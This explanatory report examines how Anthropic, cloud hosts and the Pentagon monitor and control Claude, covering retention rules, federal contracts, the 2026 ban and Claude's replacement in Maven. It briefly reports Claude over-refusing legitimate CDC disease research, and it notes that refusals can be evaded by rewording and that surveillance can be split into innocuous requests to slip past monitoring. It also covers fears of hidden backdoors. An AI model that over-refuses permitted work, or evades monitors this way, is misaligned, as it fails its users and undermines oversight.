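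AWS now keeps the data for models such as Fable 5 and does any human review itself, according to *Data retention* in the documentation for its European cloud. It does not share customers' content with the models' developers. Customers can still refuse review, but Bedrock then blocks their requests to Fable 5. Older Claude models don't require retention.

AWS now reviews the use of Fable 5, but Anthropic requires the review and decides which customers can be exempt. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with possible human review of whatever the software flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS retains only the flagged traffic, and automated systems examine it. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer to explain and can suspend access if the customer doesn't reply.

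Model developers may still learn something about individual requests. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS changed its terms in June 2026 so that it could pass Anthropic some of the metadata attached to requests from products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The metadata is meant to show Anthropic which of its products people are using. It would help Anthropic count programmers but not identify a forbidden use.

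Google's current rules let Anthropic see more of how customers use its models. For models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developers run automated tools to look for abuse. Customers must agree to share the data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's less capable models usually have no such requirement, but Anthropic recommends that customers keep 30 days of their own records.

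Anthropic's contract supports the broader kind of access. A later version of its *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic retain and review data from any model it designates as "covered", even on a cloud company's platform. On Bedrock, however, AWS holds the data and does not pass it on, so the right has limited value to Anthropic there.

Later in 2026 Anthropic offered to give up more of this access. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Software looks for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review the alerts. Anthropic developed the plan with more than 100 customers, including large banks and public-sector organizations, and intends to offer the system through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

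This suits a bank worried about a stolen password or a rogue employee, but it would do much less to enforce a usage policy against a government. If an agency's leaders had ordered the forbidden use, the alert would go to their own agency. Anthropic's examples of misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, and the software may not look for domestic surveillance at all.

### What changes for a government buyer

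Cloud companies handle government work in separate regions, which are groups of data centers with tighter rules on who may operate and use them. Models can take years to reach the most secure regions, and Azure OpenAI's top secret approval took two. AWS launched Fable 5 in two commercial regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, but not in its government regions. AWS also warns that features can vary by region, so an agency cannot assume that the commercial rules on storing and reviewing prompts apply to its own systems.

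The contract can also change when an agency buys through a reseller. Agencies often buy software from resellers that hold standing agreements with the GSA, and one of these, Carahsoft, sells Anthropic's services. Unlike Microsoft with OpenAI's models, Carahsoft passes on the developer's own contract, in this case a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted to federal law. The agency still has to follow the usage policy and cooperate with requests for information, but several changes make the policy harder to enforce.

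Under the commercial contract, Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the policy. Under the federal version, it can suspend access on its own judgment only if there is a risk to its services or an attack on them. It can also cut off an agency for breaking the terms, but only as far as federal law permits, including the Contract Disputes Act, which governs claims between agencies and their contractors. Anthropic must bring any breach claim under that law, keep providing the service until the dispute is over, and comply with the contracting officer's decisions.

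If Anthropic accused an agency of using Claude for mass surveillance, the contracting officer, a government official, would make the first decision, and the agency could probably keep using Claude while Anthropic appealed. The clauses on cutting off access and on continued service support different outcomes, and a court might read them more favorably to Anthropic. But the company would take a considerable legal risk if it cut off access before the dispute was resolved.

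The federal version also limits changes to the policy. A restriction that Anthropic adds during an agency's order normally does not apply until the next order, unless the agency buys more services in the meantime. The commercial contract lets Anthropic change its terms, or end the contract for any reason, with 30 days' notice. The federal version gives Anthropic no equivalent right to leave. An agency that buys this way therefore has a more dependable supply than a commercial customer, and Anthropic has less control over how the agency uses the model.

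### Who decides how far a ban reaches

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all Pentagon contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's February ban on commercial activity with Anthropic required each of them to choose between its Pentagon contracts and selling Claude to anyone, including hospitals and banks.

All three companies read the ban more narrowly and kept offering Claude to customers, except for work for the Pentagon. On March 5 Microsoft became the first major company to announce that it would keep offering Anthropic's products despite the designation, as Gizmodo reported. Amazon and Google took the same position.

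Lin did not block the ban until March 26, so for three weeks the cloud companies' interpretation of it determined what most customers could buy. If they had accepted Hegseth's version, Anthropic would have lost three of its main sales channels before a judge considered whether he had the authority to close them. A platform owner that interprets a ban too cautiously can extend it well beyond its legal limits.

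The companies had less freedom than this suggests. None of them kept offering Claude for Pentagon work, where the government's authority was much clearer. Outside that work, they had a commercial reason to keep selling a popular model and a good legal argument for doing so, since the formal designation rested on statutes about particular government systems and contracts, not on a general power to forbid trade. The arrangement that followed the D.C. Circuit's order in April was close to the one they had already adopted.

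A different ban in June went further than the government had ordered. On the morning of Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, administration officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

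The Commerce Department's directive prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that an order this broad left it no choice but to disable the models for everyone. At Anthropic's request, AWS revoked access for all Bedrock users, including American customers, whom the directive did not target. A cloud host usually knows which organization holds an account but not the citizenship of each person who uses it, which may be why the companies could not exclude only foreigners.

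In March the cloud companies narrowed a ban the government had aimed at their trade with Anthropic. In June the government issued a legal order to the developer, which left the cloud companies little room for interpretation. The results differed partly because of the legal basis and partly because of which company received the order. A government that wants a model removed from every marketplace can act faster through the developer than by pressing each seller.

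The June shutdown also showed that a developer can have a model withdrawn from a commercial marketplace within hours if the host cooperates. Access later returned, and AWS and Google again list Fable 5. A government order backed Anthropic's request, and AWS might have reacted differently if Anthropic had asked it to cut off a government customer over a disputed use.

The table compares the three services under their ordinary commercial arrangements. The Azure entries are based on Microsoft's public statements and its position as host, while the Amazon and Google entries are based on published terms.

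| Power | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Microsoft, under its own terms | Anthropic and AWS must both allow the use | Anthropic and Google must both allow the use |
| Forbid | Microsoft; OpenAI only through its license to Microsoft | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic or Google |
| Observe | Microsoft, as host | AWS, for models that require retention; Anthropic does not receive prompts | Google, for "Advanced AI" models; Anthropic also receives data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
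| Stop | Microsoft; OpenAI only if its license allows | AWS directly; Anthropic by suspending the customer or asking AWS to withdraw the model | Google directly; Anthropic by suspending the customer under its own terms |

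## What Anthropic could enforce once Claude was inside Palantir and Amazon systems

Anthropic can suspend a customer under its *Usage Policy* only if it learns of a violation and can cut off the customer's access. It had no technical means of doing either on the classified systems that Palantir and Amazon ran for the Pentagon.

### The 2024 partnership

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Agencies would use Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that connects language models to a customer's data. The models ran on Amazon's SageMaker service, in a Palantir environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for cloud systems holding information classified up to secret. Few companies had that accreditation, so the partnership quickly gave Anthropic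 access to customers it would otherwise have struggled to reach.

The companies expected agencies to use Claude to find patterns in large amounts of data, review documents and make decisions faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's platform, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

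The announcement did not mention restrictions on use, which were in Anthropic's contracts. At the time, Anthropic's published exceptions for government agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

Over the next year, Claude's government work expanded as the restrictions on it were loosened. By February 2026, Anthropic described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies, for work that included operational planning and cyber operations. The looser terms came in a government addendum to the general usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The terms that the Pentagon's platform partners accepted had always included the two restrictions that Anthropic later refused to drop, on mass surveillance and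 lethal autonomous warfare.

### What Anthropic could see and change

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Each was weaker or absent in Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains this model too, but to refuse less often |
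| Monitoring software | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot read the scores |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access | Platform partners accept it by contract; Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it |

Suppose a Pentagon analyst asked Claude Gov to build profiles of 50,000 Americans from location records the department had bought. If Claude complied, the monitoring software might give the request a high risk score, but Anthropic would see neither the request nor the score. If a whistleblower told Anthropic about the project, the company still could not stop it directly. Anthropic's role in putting Claude on Pentagon systems ended when it handed the model to the department or a prime contractor, and after that it could not access, alter or shut down the copy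 in use. Judge Lin called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

Most of these facts came from Anthropic's staff, chiefly Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had no control, since the government was accusing it of having too much. The government possessed the systems and had a strong reason to contradict Ramasamy, but it offered no evidence that he was wrong.

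Anthropic could not quietly change Claude through an update either. A deployed model is static and does not learn from use or change over time. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the customer has to replace the old one. The cloud hosts and the Pentagon first run their own security tests and evaluations. Testers give the new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon then decides whether to install the new version.

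### Refusals that travel with the model

Training was the only control Anthropic could exercise without a connection to the Pentagon's systems. A model trained to refuse a request will tend to refuse it on any computer, although users can sometimes get around this by rewording the request.

Claude's refusals can affect agencies that nobody meant to restrict, as happened to the CDC with commercial Claude in 2025. The court record does not describe the prompts that Claude refused, but an agency that studies dangerous diseases has to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic intended its fix to let the CDC use Claude in a way that suited the agency's "mission and expertise". In a message in the court record, Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved".

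Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The incident is also limited evidence about the Pentagon, because only refusals that came from Claude's training would have carried over to a classified network. The commercial version has monitoring software that can intervene, and the record does not establish whether that software or the training caused the refusals.

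Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often, and says the model is less likely to decline requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. The company could in theory have trained it to refuse mass surveillance, but this would be hard to get right because requests seldom reveal their purpose. A list of phone numbers might belong to suspected foreign spies or to people who attended a protest in Ohio. An agency could also divide a surveillance program into thousands of harmless-looking requests, each to summarize a different person's records.

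The Pentagon's tests would limit this power further. If Claude refused tasks the department planned to give it, testers would probably notice and could reject the new version. A trained refusal would therefore constrain the Pentagon most if Anthropic could hide it from the testers. Hidden restrictions became a large part of the government's case.

### The conversation about Venezuela

The dispute over the January 2026 raid on Venezuela shows how little Anthropic could learn on its own about Claude's use. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterward, at one of Palantir's regular meetings with Anthropic, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved, and worried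 that it might resist its model's use in a military operation. According to a senior Defense Department official, the executive then reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that this account was false. He said the company had not discussed the matter with partners or expressed concerns to them "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

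Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, declared in court for the government that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of the use in a comment to a vendor whose software supports operations. He considered this especially serious because the contract with the prime contractor clearly permitted the use. Lin noted that the administrative record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use.

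Both sides agree that Anthropic talked to Palantir, but the evidence does not establish what the Anthropic official said or meant. A Palantir executive, whose largest customers include the military, could easily have heard a question about Claude's performance as a complaint. Anthropic took no action.

None of these accounts explains how Anthropic first learned that officials had used Claude. Anthropic could not see their prompts, so it had to rely on Palantir, the government or the press. The Pentagon learned of Anthropic's reaction from a Palantir executive, who had to interpret the conversation before passing it on, and Palantir had its own interest in keeping the Pentagon satisfied.

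Albergotti also wrote that Claude had played no meaningful role in the raid that seized Maduro. He estimated, from conversations with people at Palantir, that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of the company's customized applications. If he is right, even Palantir might have found it hard to say exactly how much Claude contributed to the operation.

### The government's case

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude could drift, or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that because nobody can fully inspect how a large model works, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box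 controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

Michael also objected that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" over the military, because its restrictions went beyond what the law required. He said the company had demanded an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. The memo also cited the conversation about Venezuela and Anthropic's statements to the press, which he described as increasingly hostile.

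The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. In its view, a company that can withhold, alter or set conditions on an important technology creates a risk for the military even if it does not intend sabotage. According to Albergotti, military planners feared that they might rely on Palantir's software and then discover during an operation that a supplier's rules prevented them from using it.

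Albergotti compared Anthropic unfavorably with a fighter jet maker that warns the military the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force but does not demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main argument was that current models are too unreliable. The company could have given the Pentagon its test results and left the decision to commanders. The comparison works less well for mass domestic surveillance, which Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes as a violation of fundamental rights. A more reliable model would make such surveillance easier without making it more acceptable.

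### How Anthropic and the courts answered

In April 2026, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before using them. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

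The government gradually stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risks of new versions. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The warning about drift did not hold up either, because a deployed model does not change.

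Lin also found little evidence for the alleged demand for an approval role. The only support was Michael's account of the December 2025 meeting, which described calling the company for exceptions. In principle, a ban with exceptions gives the military more freedom than a ban without them, though an officer might have had to wait for the company's answer during an operation.

The remaining fear was that Anthropic would tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lawfare described this as a concern that undisclosed guardrails would put the company's private view of morality into the product. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and that the government had not shown its tests to be inadequate. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Many suppliers of ordinary software could also try to slip unwanted functions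 into an update.

Her confidence in testing may be too high. Prompts that imitate expected work should reveal refusals that often interfere with that work, but they could miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Testing has the same limit for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and an any-lawful-use clause would not fix it, because a developer willing to tamper with its model in secret could sign the clause and tamper anyway. The government's lawyers came close to admitting this when they wrote that the risk existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by accepting the department's terms.

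The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to future versions. According to Bot Mutiny, it reasoned that the Pentagon could not escape the influence of Anthropic's training by keeping an old model, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the statute when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Even if the majority misread the statute, it could still be right that the Pentagon depends on new versions.

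The two courts were largely considering different periods of time. Lin's findings show that Anthropic could do almost nothing to a copy of Claude already in use. The majority was considering a department that wants a better model every few months and has to get it from Anthropic, which gave the company considerable influence over what the Pentagon could use next year.

The majority also accepted the Pentagon's reason for excluding Claude completely, which was that a narrower ban would have required a slow and expensive inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. This suggests that the Pentagon, too, would have had to ask its contractors where and how they were using Claude.

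### Whether unenforceable terms still matter

Anthropic's best defense in court was that it could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude. This was also an awkward admission, because restrictions that the Pentagon could break unnoticed might seem worthless as protection against surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Outside the military, contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies appear to have treated Anthropic's policy as binding. Albergotti reported that they asked the company for exceptions in 2025 and that it refused to allow some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The contractors would have had little reason to ask if they planned to ignore the rules. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* describes agencies that felt stifled by the policy.

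Contractors ask Anthropic for permission because they have something to lose. Palantir had accepted Anthropic's policy in order to offer Claude, so building a forbidden surveillance tool would have put Palantir in breach. Such a tool also takes engineers, managers and lawyers to build, any of whom might object or tell someone. The policy was therefore better suited to preventing a planned program than to catching an analyst who typed a forbidden request. The law enforcement cases don't show how often the policy prevented such programs. A contractor that Anthropic turned down could have used another company's model, and there would be no record of one that never asked.

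Anthropic said in February 2026 that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This is weak evidence, because the company could not see what its military users were doing. Officials might never have wanted the forbidden uses, might have dropped a plan after reading the contract, or might have gone ahead without telling anyone. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the refusals to law enforcement contractors, unless Anthropic thought those refusals came under its broader civilian policy.

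The Pentagon's determination to remove the two restrictions suggests that they mattered, but there are at least three other explanations for it. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could shut Claude off, and anyone who believed that would have feared the restrictions far more than their real effect justified. Hegseth had also ordered any-lawful-use language for every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic could have encouraged other developers to ask for their own. And Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. For any of these reasons, officials might have fought just as hard over terms that had never stopped them from doing anything.

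The Pentagon's other threat is better evidence that it valued Anthropic's cooperation. On February 24, Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defense. Three days later he ordered the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The department already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not turn off, but it still needed Anthropic to permit their use, provide technical support and supply new versions.

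Anthropic's main leverage was therefore its control over the supply of future models. If it discovered a breach, it could refuse to provide the next model, or try to withdraw the partners' right to use the current one. Withdrawal would depend on contracts that the companies have not published, and Palantir or Amazon would have to carry it out. Suing for breach would be a weaker response, because Anthropic would need proof from classified systems it could not inspect, and would struggle to put a price on the harm, since most of it would fall on the people under surveillance.

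Publicity gave Anthropic some further influence. A leaked secret program would embarrass the Pentagon more if it violated a signed promise than if the contract allowed it. Officials were clearly sensitive to public criticism. Michael's memo counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk, and Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation. But using publicity also harmed Anthropic. Hegseth and Trump announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms.

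Anthropic's restrictions had some effect before a project began, when contractors and officials were deciding what to build, but very little once Claude was running. Their effect also depended on how badly the Pentagon needed Anthropic's next model. In early 2026 Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the department's classified systems, and an official told reporters that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

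## Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's Maven system

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude from its classified systems. US forces were using Claude in a war against Iran when the work began. Most public evidence about the change concerns Maven, the intelligence and targeting system that Palantir runs for the military.

### What Claude did in Maven

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources so that military staff can spot points of interest, analyze intelligence and decide on targets faster. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Maven is the Pentagon's flagship AI program, and Palantir's related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

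Claude mostly did reading and summarizing in Maven. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, described it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons.

Other accounts describe Claude's work as closer to combat. Capital Brief, citing sources who spoke to the Washington Post, reported that Claude was a key part of the campaign in Iran, where Maven was identifying targets in real time and ranking them. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a summary can affect which target an officer looks at first. But the Post's sources were describing what Maven produced, and Claude was one component of that system. If Albergotti's estimate for Palantir's applications also applies to Maven,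 language models were a small part of it, and most of it would have kept working without Claude.

Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has given the most dramatic figures for what AI adds. He told CBS in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). With a 40-hour week, that would cut 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figures don't separate the language model from the rest of the software. Even if the true saving is a tenth as large, a headquarters that had reorganized its planning around Maven could not easily have gone back to doing the work by hand, so the Pentagon needed a working replacement before it turned Claude off.

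### What people expected in March

On March 4, five days after the order to remove Claude, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with "Claude code". One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not find out how long that would take.

The same week, a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

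These statements are about different jobs. Palantir's engineers can probably install another approved model quickly, as with any gateway, but Reuters' source was talking about what people had built around Claude.

Suppose that in one Maven workflow, Claude lists every location mentioned in field reports and other software plots them on a map. Claude has always written latitudes as decimals, such as 34.5. The model that replaces it copies the style of the reports and writes 34.30, meaning 34 degrees and 30 minutes. The mapping software reads this as a decimal and places the point about 22 kilometers too far south, with no error message. An engineer could fix the prompt in minutes, but only after someone noticed the mistake by comparing the map with a set of correct answers.

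Reuters' wording makes it hard to tell how many workflows had this kind of dependence. "Claude code" may refer to the programming tool Claude Code, and software that engineers wrote with it would keep running without Claude. But one source expected Palantir to rebuild parts of Maven, so at least some of the workflows probably sent requests to Claude. Kahn's comparison with a chatbot suggests that the workflows were simpler than the agents that cause the most trouble when a model changes, but she expected the heaviest users, who had built the most customized workflows, to have the hardest time.

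Neither forecast covered the security reviews that a replacement had to pass before it could enter a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that installing Microsoft Office takes months. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on the military's unclassified systems in February. Palantir's platform could work with several models, but it was allowed to run only one on the networks where Maven mattered most.

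Officials and users gave longer estimates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gives the longest estimate in its headline.

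### How long it took

The table lists the main dates. The last one comes from an October 5 BBC report, which the Korean journalist 정 (2026) summarized the next day in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth order the removal of Claude and give the Pentagon six months |
| Early March | Under 10 | The Pentagon begins testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
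| March 6 | 7 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| March 20 | 21 | A Marine Corps colonel says the service will not use Claude in Maven |
| April 2 | 34 | A second memo restarts the 180 days |
| About early May | About 65 | Emil Michael says the department has deployed OpenAI's and xAI's models |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved, and all of Maven's "months ago" |
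| September 29 | 214 | The deadline in the second memo |
| October 5 | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The deadline for removing Anthropic's technology moved twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo allowing 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* revealed that memo. Breaking Defense (2026) later obtained an April memo that moved the deadline to September 29. The April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

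That deletion suggests the new memo had a legal purpose. Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier, though she left the department free to stop using Claude. A memo that ordered the removal without calling Anthropic a risk would have been easier to defend in her court. The 27 extra days may have come from restarting the deadline period, so they are weak evidence of technical trouble.

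Davies also allowed units to apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Each unit had to show that the work directly supported national security operations and that no viable alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Targeting in Iran could have met that test in March. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether any unit applied.

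The Marine Corps stopped much sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marines' Project Dynamis, told Rozouvan and Barton that the service would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's guidance (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*). He did not name another model or describe any workflow that the Marines had to move, so his statement is not evidence that they replaced Claude quickly.

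Maven as a whole probably changed over in the spring or early summer. By Stanley's estimate, the earliest start for the Iran work was the second half of April. Around the beginning of May, Michael said that the department had deployed xAI's and OpenAI's models and was comparing them with what it had used before, but he did not specify whether this included Maven (Stocktwits, *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September he told reporters all of Maven's work had moved "months ago". If that means at least two months, the move was finished by about July 10, 133 days after the order, and may have taken less than three months.

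The rest took longer. According to 정's summary, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August and was about two months late because Claude was built into several systems. But October 5 is about five weeks after the end of August, and only six days after the deadline in the April memo.

### Why the military could keep working

The Pentagon avoided a gap by continuing to use Claude after banning it. Fortune (2026) reported on March 7 that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly. Officials had planned for an overlap before the final break. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior administration official as saying there would "have to be an orderly replacement" if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

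Anthropic cooperated. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in early March that he did not want troops to lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations" and that the company had discussed a smooth transition with the Pentagon. But the overlap didn't depend entirely on Anthropic's cooperation, because the company could not turn off the copies already on classified networks. Those copies could keep working after Hegseth's six months ended, while the last systems moved to other models.

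If Maven had sent its requests to computers that Anthropic controlled, the company or a cautious cloud host could have ended the service on the day of the ban, much as commercial users lost Fable 5 within hours in June. Maven's staff would then have had to work without a language model until another one passed its security review. The Maven case is therefore good evidence about a planned replacement with a long overlap, but it is little evidence of how a sudden loss would have affected Maven's work.

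The overlap is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated reason for the ban. Davies had told commanders that Anthropic's products posed an unacceptable risk on every system and network, yet the department used them in a war for months afterward. Officials may have decided that losing Claude mid-campaign was the greater danger. They may also have worried mainly about new versions, as the government's lawyers later told Lin, and found the copies already installed tolerable.

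### The replacement models

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. By early March the Pentagon had also brought in xAI and was trying to get Google's models approved for classified work. Sankar said in October that the department was using models from all three companies, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that application developers choose which model to use. Several models therefore appear to have replaced Claude.

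In the Pentagon's most formal comparison, 25 "power users" tried models from OpenAI, Google and xAI so that officials could see which the users preferred. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, described the tests as still under way in June. The Pentagon has not published the results.

A sample of 25 people can reveal a strong preference but not a slight one. If they chose between two equally good models at random, a split of 17 to 8 or wider would happen about one time in nine. At least 18 would have to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Preference is also a poor substitute for accuracy in intelligence work, because people may prefer a fluent summary that leaves out a crucial report.

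Michael has compared the models in public several times. In March, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, he said Claude was "particularly" good at coding, xAI's model was good with real-time content, and Gemini benefited from Google's ownership of YouTube. Around May he again pointed to the data behind Google's models, including email and home cameras, and suggested that the companies' models might become more alike over time. These remarks are mostly about where each developer gets its data and don't establish how well its model can summarize a classified report.

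In September he said that military users of Maven who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

Six months earlier, by contrast, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors had said that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools and thought them better than the alternatives, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star. Those users and the ones Michael cited may be different people. Both groups may also have been right when they spoke, because OpenAI had released better models in the meantime. The Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of a product it was removing, so Maven's users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older Claude.

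A comparison of that kind can show whether Maven got worse in absolute terms, and Michael's account suggests it did not. It can't show whether the Pentagon would have done better with Anthropic's latest model, and that missed improvement is the loss that matters when a customer gives up a supplier for good. The slow timetable helped, since each month of delay gave the other developers more time to catch up with the version of Claude that Maven's users knew.

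An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with it produces as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with the unclassified GenAI.mil portal and blamed the portal's limits, because it offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Most of the difference could therefore remain even if the portal offered Claude.

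### Whether the change disrupted operations

Sankar said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, and Michael said that the transition had "been great". The evidence that it caused problems is thinner and less direct. Users resisted the order in March, and the BBC reported that the removal was behind schedule. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn feared that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, a problem that would be hard to see from outside.

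The migration could have run late without disrupting operations. Keeping Claude until its replacement was ready is the obvious way to protect operations, but it takes longer. The claims of a late migration and undisturbed operations conflict only if work in Maven suffered after the change, and no public account contains a clear example of that.

Everyone who has described the change had a reason to say it went smoothly. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo against it. When he spoke on September 10, the D.C. Circuit had not yet ruled on the designation, and admitting that the ban had hurt troops in wartime would have embarrassed him and the department. Sankar's company held the Maven contracts, and he said in the same interview that the ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Customers who heard that the Pentagon had struggled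 to replace Claude might doubt that Palantir's platform let them switch models easily. The source who called the swap simple was also close to Palantir.

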